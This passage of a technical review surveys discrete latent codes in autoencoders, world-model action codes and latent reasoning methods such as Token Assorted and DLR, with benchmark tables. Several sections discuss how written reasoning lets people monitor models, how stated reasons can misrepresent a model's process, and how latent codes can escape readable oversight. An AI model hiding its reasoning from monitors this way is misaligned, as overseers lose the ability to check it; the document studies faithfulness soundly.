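*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) tries to supply the missing assumption through the shape of the code. Its autoencoder, QLAE, gives each latent dimension its own codebook of ten numbers and rounds each coordinate to the nearest one. The possible codes form a grid, as in finite scalar quantisation, but the network learns where the grid lines go. Moving one value shifts every code that uses it, which encourages the decoder to treat that value the same way everywhere. QLAE also uses unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simple mappings.

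The main score is modularity. For each latent dimension, Hsu and colleagues measure how much information it carries about each known factor, as a share of that factor's entropy. Suppose the shares for three factors are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The largest makes up 0.8 of the total, and rescaling so that an even spread gives 0 turns this into (0.8 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 0.7. A dimension that tracks a single factor scores 1. These are averages over four sets of images:

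| Model | Latent code | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | continuous | 0.40 |
| β-VAE (a VAE with a reweighted KL term) | continuous | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | one codebook of 512 vectors | 0.58 |
| QLAE without weight decay | ten numbers per dimension | 0.63 |
| QLAE with a shared codebook | ten numbers for all dimensions | 0.68 |
| QLAE | ten numbers per dimension | 0.76 |

Ordinary vector quantisation did better than the plain autoencoder but no better than the continuous β-VAE. The further gain came from combining the grid with weight decay. This doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues, because the grid and the weight decay are both assumptions about the data.

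Those assumptions suit the test images, which come from independent factors with a limited number of values. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted their method to such benchmarks, and that they don't understand why it works so well. The score ranged from 0.95 on simple computer-generated shapes to 0.61 on camera images of a robot arm.

They did check for a causal effect by changing one dimension at a time and decoding the result. In computer-generated scenes of a robot, each dimension usually changed one property, such as the lighting or wall colour, and sometimes two. The evidence is a set of example images, with no success rate. Distinctness was weaker, because QLAE had twice as many dimensions as there were factors and often spread one factor over several of them.

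Crafter is a harder case because the number of objects in a frame varies and each can appear almost anywhere. Nobody seems to have repeated the heatmap test on a world model with this kind of code.

### Adding the meaning from outside

A more direct solution is to specify what the network's internal variables should mean. Concept bottleneck models do this by basing predictions on "intermediate, ideally human-understandable concepts" (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026, *What's in the Bottle?*). A bird classifier might first estimate the shape of the beak and the colour of the wings, then predict the species from those estimates alone. A person can inspect the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

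According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, concept bottleneck models often lose accuracy, and their concept layer can leak information that the named concepts don't cover. If "beak shape" has the value 0.73 instead of yes or no, the extra digits can encode something else about the bird. The paper's remedy is to penalise the information that the concept layer carries about the image while preserving what the task needs.

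Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, combine a concept layer with a codebook. They found that features of different image patches tend to collapse into a few dimensions during training, which makes the concepts harder to tell apart. Their method, implicit vector quantisation, uses the codebook to keep the features diverse, but the features that reach the concept layer stay continuous, so this is not a discrete bottleneck. The abstract reports better classification and more interpretable concepts. However, according to Papernotes' *Escaping Low-Rank Traps*, a third-party summary, training compares the concept scores with labels, so the concepts get their meaning from the labels rather than the codebook.

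Liu describes the Semantic VQ-VAE, a related approach without a concept layer, from work on "neural language of thought" models. It quantises each factor of an image separately. Its codes can correspond to independent factors, but Liu says this depends on training designed to produce such codes.

### Codes for actions

Newer work on world models has shifted from codes for frames to codes for actions. A latent action model compares two consecutive frames and infers a code for what happened between them. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Both can be trained on video without a record of which buttons the player pressed. According to *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (2026), LAPO and Genie used discrete codes for games, and LAPA brought the approach to robots.

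Action codes are easier to test than frame codes because researchers can compare them with the real actions. If a code means "move left", it should have that effect in any scene. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, tested this in Crafter. They took transitions with the same true action and applied the code inferred in one scene to another. Their leakage score is near 0 if the code works equally well in both, and 1 if it merely copies the next frame. They also measured how much more accurate the predicted frame was with the inferred code than with a random one:

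| Method | Latent action | Leakage | Gain over a random code (dB) | Episodes in which the agent collected wood, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | discrete | 0.42 | 9.14 | 35.5 |
| AdaWorld | continuous | 0.01 | 0.15 | 43.5 |
| CoMo | continuous | 0.44 | 7.43 | 80.5 |
| CLAW | continuous | 0.28 | 8.31 | 86.0 |

LAPO's codes had a large causal effect on the predictions, but part of their meaning depended on the scene. CoMo shows that a continuous latent variable doesn't prevent this, and it leaked more than LAPO in three other games. AdaWorld's near-zero leakage means little, because its predictions barely depended on the latent action.

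CLAW lowers leakage with a training term that penalises any latent action from which the next frame can be predicted without the current one. The discrete method was much worse at collecting wood, which a random agent did in 25 per cent of episodes. The systems differ in more than quantisation, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of discrete codes.

Tests on other data also tend to favour continuous latent actions. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that vector quantisation worked poorly on complex actions in everyday video. In *CARE* (2026), a classifier identified a robot's task from the first frame and nine latent actions. Its accuracy was 64.1 per cent with LAPA's discrete codes, 71.2 per cent with CoMo and 84.2 per cent with CARE's continuous latent actions. Its accuracy with the first frame alone was 31.0 per cent, so the discrete codes still carried useful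 information.

*Beyond Prediction Gain* (2026) argues that a latent should count as an action only if it adds information about the action beyond what the current state and other shortcuts already provide. Good prediction isn't enough to show this, because a code for "the screen gets darker" could improve predictions in Crafter without describing anything the player did.

*Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the inconsistency to the same gap in the training objective that leaves frame codes without fixed meanings. The loss compares each prediction only with its own clip, so "forward" can have one latent in a forest and another in a city. The paper adds a term that matches each latent action to the change it causes, as measured by the same frozen video network for every clip.

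To test this, they trained a probe to recognise eight actions in first-person video and applied it to third-person video. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.63, compared with 0.48 for AdaWorld. In the opposite direction, the scores were 0.59 and 0.50. Both systems use continuous latent actions, so the improvement came from giving different clips a common reference, not from quantisation.

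## Discrete codes in place of written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning already works through a discrete bottleneck, because it must choose each token before it computes the next. Anyone can read the result, but producing it is slow, since the model runs once for every token and many tokens only keep the sentences grammatical. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of the writing with internal states that the model feeds back to itself. The aim is to take fewer steps and pass on more information in each.

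Passing on a hidden vector instead of a token could carry far more information per step. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 130,000, or about 17 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, a common size in models with 8 billion parameters, takes up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, nearly 3,900 times as many. The network can probably use only a small part of this capacity, because slight errors would scramble the last digits of each number.

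Tokens and attention both carry information from one step to the next. Attention gives each layer access to vectors from earlier positions, but only those from lower layers. A result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a token, so a chain of reasoning with more dependent steps than the network has layers must pass through the text. This matters to people who monitor models for mistakes or bad intentions, because some of the intermediate results in a long chain have to pass through text they can read. The text can still mislead them, since a model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its answer. A model that feeds back whole vectors can run such a chain without producing anything readable. Discrete codes limit how much information is fed back at each step, but a reader still has to find out what they mean.

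### The Latent Transformer

*Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables* (Kaiser, Roy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Latent Transformer, an early translation system that generates codes before text to save time rather than to reason. Its autoencoder learns to compress the target sentence into one code for every eight tokens, and a second network learns to predict those codes from the source sentence. To translate, the system predicts the codes one at a time, then generates all the tokens at once from the codes and the source. A 24-token sentence takes three code steps and one parallel step instead of 24 steps.

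On English-to-German translation, the Latent Transformer scored 19.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. An ordinary transformer that kept only one candidate translation scored 22.7. The Latent Transformer took 105 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 408 for the ordinary transformer, although the two systems ran on different software. The paper describes the speedup as an order of magnitude, which probably refers to the Latent Transformer's 8 milliseconds per sentence when translating 64 sentences together. It gives no such figure for the ordinary transformer.

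Because of codebook collapse, plain vector quantisation used only 5 per cent of its 65,536 codes and scored 2.78. When Kaiser and colleagues split each vector in two and gave each half its own codebook of 256 entries, code use rose to 74.5 per cent and the score to 19.7. A version with 14-bit binary codes reached 19.8. The team didn't examine what any code meant.

### Token Assorted: codes first, then text

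In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a VQ-VAE to turn every 16 tokens of written mathematical reasoning into one of 1,024 codes, or 10 bits. They then fine-tuned Llama models on solutions in which codes replaced the opening tokens, up to 256 of them, and the rest stayed as text. The number replaced varied at random, so the models trained on many mixtures of codes and text.

These are averages over seven mathematics tests:

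| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, % | Accuracy with codes and text, % | Tokens, written | Tokens, codes and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.1 | 17.8 | 655 | 518 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.2 | 28.1 | 643 | 514 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 33.4 | 37.9 | 579 | 514 |

The average saving was 17 per cent, and accuracy rose. The largest gain in the abstract, 13.3 points on a Chinese university entrance examination, amounts to four more correct answers on a 30-question test.

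Most of the reasoning was still in words. When Su and colleagues replaced all of it with codes, the largest model's accuracy fell to 15.0 per cent, not far above the 9.6 per cent of a model they had trained to answer without reasoning. Codes did much better on logic puzzles with simple, repetitive language. On one set, ProsQA, accuracy rose from 77.5 to 96.2 per cent while the average output shrank from 49 tokens to 11.

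It is unclear why hiding part of the text should improve accuracy. Su and colleagues show, for two questions, that the model with codes attends more to numbers and to words such as "earns". The random mixing may also have made the training data more varied. A run that replaced each hidden stretch with one meaningless token would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

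### Reasoning drawn as a picture

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, remove the written reasoning entirely. They argue that continuous latent reasoning is hard to train because no step has a correct vector to aim for. With discrete codes, each step has a correct code to predict, so ordinary next-token training works. They compare their method with others, including Coconut, an early continuous method that uses the model's last hidden vector as its next input. In this comparison, which takes its baseline results from other papers, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 16.9 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K with Coconut and 27.4 per cent when trained to answer directly.

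Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) gets its codes from pictures of text. A program draws each written solution as a square image, and an encoder from DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads documents, compresses the image into vectors. A square L pixels wide gives (L/64)² vectors. A short solution that fits in a square 192 pixels wide becomes 9 vectors, and 2,048 tokens of reasoning in the largest square, 1,024 pixels wide, become 256 vectors.

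Each vector then gets one of 10,000 codes, which carry at most 13.3 bits each. The quantisation is stochastic because the program adds random noise to the vector before finding the nearest entry. In the four-entry codebook from the start of this reference, (0.9, 0.2) normally gets the code (1, 0). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.4), the vector moves to (0.4, 0.6) and gets (0, 1) instead. Entries that would otherwise never be chosen are therefore sometimes chosen, so training continues to update them.

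A decoder, also from DeepSeek-OCR2, learns to turn the codes back into the written solution. Early in training the codes are poor, so Chang and colleagues use a curriculum in which the decoder also practises on the unquantised vectors:

L = L_text(codes) + α L_text(vectors) + 0.25 L_VQ

L_text is the cross-entropy of the written solution, and L_VQ has the same form as in VQGAN. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 during the first pass through the data, after which the decoder receives only codes. This resembles the continuous-first training that helped VQGAN keep more dimensions, but here quantisation is present from the start.

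Chang and colleagues next add the 10,000 codes to the language model's vocabulary. They first train only the layers that connect the codes to the model, then train the whole model to continue each question with its codes and the answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own codes and answers. It receives a reward for a correct answer, a smaller one for correct formatting, and a "process" reward. For the process reward, the decoder turns the codes into text, and a frozen language model tries to answer the question using that text.

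### Accuracy, length and ablations

These results are for Qwen3-VL models, which handle both text and images. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, GSM-Hard repeats GSM8K with much larger numbers, and SVAMP and MultiArith are easier word problems:

| Test and model size | No reasoning, % | Written, % | DLR before reinforcement learning, % | DLR, full, % | Tokens, written | Codes, full DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
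| GSM8K, 4 billion | 26.2 | 81.2 | 48.0 | 63.3 | 127 | 6.5 |
| GSM-Hard, 4 billion | 9.5 | 53.4 | 14.7 | 18.3 | 191 | 7.0 |
| SVAMP, 4 billion | 70.0 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 72.7 | 56 | 3.8 |
| MultiArith, 4 billion | 85.6 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 59 | 4.3 |
| MATH-500, 2 billion | 20.8 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 325 | 28.9 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | 33.5 | 69.4 | 39.8 | 54.0 | 311 | 29.5 |

DLR made reasoning about 20 times shorter on the school problems and 10 times shorter on MATH-500. It beat the continuous methods on nearly every test, but written reasoning was usually far more accurate. The comparison with written reasoning favours DLR, because the models with written reasoning had no reinforcement learning. Before its own reinforcement learning, DLR led written reasoning on MATH-500 by only 0.2 points at 2 billion parameters and trailed it by almost 30 points at 8 billion.

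Results on GSM-Hard suggest that the codes act as an information bottleneck, although Chang and colleagues say they do not. Seven codes carry at most 93 bits, and a single seven-digit intermediate result takes about 23 bits. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, however, since Render-of-Thought (RoT) used 32 continuous vectors and scored only 14.1 per cent on the same benchmark.

The ablations show how much each part of the method matters:

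- Without the first training stage, which connects the codes to the model, GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.3 to 49.6 per cent. Without the second, it fell to 21.4, worse than no reasoning.
- Removing only the process reward lowered accuracy to 59.6 per cent.
- Accuracy improved as the codebook grew from 2,500 to 10,000 entries, then levelled off up to 40,000.
- Halving the font size cut the average from 5.2 codes to 2.8 and lowered average accuracy on the four school tests, before reinforcement learning, from 57.3 to 51.7 per cent.
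- Qwen's own image encoder needed 31.4 codes and reached 54.2 per cent.

Chang and colleagues report no ablation that replaces the picture with an encoder that reads the text directly, so it is unclear whether drawing the text is necessary. They call DLR the first discrete latent reasoning framework, but "Token Assorted" had used discrete latent codes for reasoning in 2025. They do not cite that paper or its results in their comparison.

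### Sixty-four invented tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a rival method that has no text decoder. It adds 64 new tokens to a language model, each carrying at most 6 bits, and lets the model produce up to 128 of them before it responds. In the first round of training, the sequence contains the question, a written solution, a string of random new tokens and the answer. The new tokens have access to the written solution, but the answer's positions do not. Because the tokens are random, their hidden vectors must carry any useful information about the solution. In later rounds the model chooses the tokens itself, first with the written solution and then from the question alone, and reinforcement learning improves the choice.

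With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method solved 90.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems using an average of 144 tokens. The same model with written reasoning and reinforcement learning solved 92.6 per cent using 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. These counts include the response, which is ordinary text and can also contain working. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the method used an average of 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of those can be invented tokens, so the model probably still did much of its reasoning in words.

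When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the new tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent, about the level of the original model. Keeping only the first 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6 per cent. The model therefore depends on the tokens and their order, although some of the drop from shuffling may occur because shuffled strings are unlike its training data. Neither test shows what a token means. They also found that a few tokens became very common and most stayed rare, as with words in a language. They take this as a sign of meaningful concepts, but random typing produces a similar pattern.

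### Whether decoded text shows what the model used

Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns, and say their decoder reduces these concerns by turning the codes into readable text. But that decoder also receives the question, so if both the question and the decoded text mention $50, the number may have come from the question rather than the codes. DLR's decoder gives better evidence of what the codes contain, because it receives only the codes. Still, six codes carry about 80 bits, too few to specify every word of a solution, so the decoder has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training.

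One printed example asks what Eliza earns for 45 hours at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times the rate after 40 hours. The decoded text is about Ethan, but it contains the right calculations: 40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, and 400 + 60. Another example asks when a lemon tree that costs $90 and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year will start to make money. The decoded text shows 90 multiplied by $1.50 and then by 12, which has nothing to do with the problem, yet the model correctly answers one year.

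Chang and colleagues treat such errors as noise in the decoder. But in the lemon example, the codes may instead have held no useful reasoning, and the model may have guessed the answer from the question. Even accurate decoded text would show only that the codes contain a solution, since the model could ignore them and work out the answer again. The process reward doesn't show that the model uses the codes either, because it is given when the decoded text helps a second model answer. That second model also receives the question and may not need the text.

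Setting codes by hand, as in the 100-state machine of Codebook Features, would be a better test. In Eliza's case, an experimenter could look for a replacement code that changes the decoded overtime from 5 hours to 6. If the model uses the codes as the decoder does, its answer should change from $460 to $472. If it recomputes the answer from the question, the answer should stay at $460. Random replacements at the same position would show how often any change disturbs the answer. Replacements that change the answer but not the decoded text would reveal information that the decoder misses. Chang and colleagues report none of these tests. Their closest test, an ablation, stopped the model after four codes and lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points, so the later codes are useful, but perhaps not for the reasons in the decoded text.

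### One latent, different strategies

A latent that leads a model to use one strategy on one problem can lead it to use a different strategy on the next. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* tests for this with continuous latents. Its benchmark has six kinds of task, including sorting, addition and linear equations, with three strategies for each. For 3x + 6 = 21, one strategy is to subtract 6 first, which gives 3x = 15, and another is to divide by 3 first, which gives x + 2 = 7. A program can identify the strategy from the written steps.

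The paper distinguishes weak recovery, in which the latent identifies the strategy within each problem, from strong recovery, in which it does so with the same labels everywhere. With X for the problem, S for the strategy and Z for the latent, and treating Z as discrete, the distances from the two ideals are

weak: H(Z|X, S) + H(S|X, Z)

strong: H(Z|S) + H(S|Z)

Suppose Z = 1 means "subtract first" in half the equations and "divide first" in the other half, Z = 2 means the other strategy in each case, and both strategies are equally common. Anyone who knows the equation can work out the strategy from Z, so the weak distance is zero. Without the equation, Z gives no information about the strategy, so the strong distance is 2 bits, the maximum. The scrambled bit in the cats-and-dogs example has the same defect.

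To measure consistency across problems, the researchers drew a latent for one problem, reused it on another of the same kind, and counted how often the strategy stayed the same. If the three strategies were equally common and the latent had no effect, the strategy would match about a third of the time. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the benchmark, then added a latent of 64 numbers. With the usual variational bound, the models still wrote valid solutions, but the latent did not carry a strategy from one problem to another.

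The remedy gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the original model to predict. In the equation, the first step is a choice, and most of what follows is nearly automatic. With this weighting, latents did transfer strategies between problems, and the solutions stayed valid. Giving more weight to the easy tokens weakened the effect. The result is limited because the researchers had taught the models a known set of strategies on artificial tasks. The same region of the latent space could also represent different strategies in different kinds of task, so a reader would need separate dictionaries for sorting and for equations.

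The test would work equally well for discrete reasoning codes. If a DLR code decodes to "multiply by 3" in one problem, an experimenter could insert it into other problems and check whether the model multiplies by 3 there. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report such a transfer.
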